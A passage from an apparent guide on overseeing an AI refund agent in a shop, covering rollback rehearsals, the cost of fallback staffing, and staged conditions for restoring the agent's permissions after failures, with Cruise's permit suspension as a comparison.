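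The shop should therefore rehearse a rollback about a month before each expiry date by switching the agent off for one morning and having employees settle 50 complaints. The rehearsal takes five hours and costs about $100, and it may well reveal that two of the employees' accounts no longer work. Having a written plan does not make the rehearsal unnecessary. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but one employee told investigators that staff "aborted" it after the crash because it was "too manually intensive". A realistic rehearsal would probably have exposed that problem.

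The original proposal to expand the agent's autonomy should also include the cost of keeping a fallback. If paying for some spare staff time would cancel out the shop's savings, the expansion saves money only when nothing goes wrong.

### Restoring permission

When California suspended Cruise, it also told the company what it would need to show before it could apply to have the permits back. The questions, listed in Cruise's filing, asked for the cause of the crash, the changes the company had made, and how it had tested them. They also asked for updated training and safety procedures, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete information at first. A shop could use similar conditions:

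1. Someone has found the cause and can reproduce the failure.
2. The repaired agent handles the failed cases correctly, along with new cases like them.
3. The shop has told the people affected and undone what it can.
4. With employees approving every refund, the repaired agent meets the original promotion threshold on new cases.
5. Someone other than the agent's manager approves the return, starting with a small share of cases.

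The original threshold matters because an error rate below the demotion limit can still be too high to earn the permission. An agent that has improved from 8% errors to 5% would usually no longer trigger the weekly alarm, but it would not have earned the permission at 5%.

Not every rollback needs all five steps. If the agent lost its permission because the evidence expired, new results and a signature may be enough. If seven errors in 100 were bad luck, there is no fault to repair, but the shop should confirm this with a few hundred more cases before it drops the approval requirement again.

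After a rare, severe failure, a run without another one is very weak evidence that a repair worked. An agent that sends money to the wrong account once in 5,000 refunds has an 82% chance of processing the next 1,000 without repeating the error, even if nobody repairs it. So the shop has to find the cause and test the repair directly.

If nobody can find the cause, the shop can restore the permission only after making that failure impossible, for instance by having the payment system reject refunds to any card other than the one used for the order. Otherwise, an employee should keep approving every refund.
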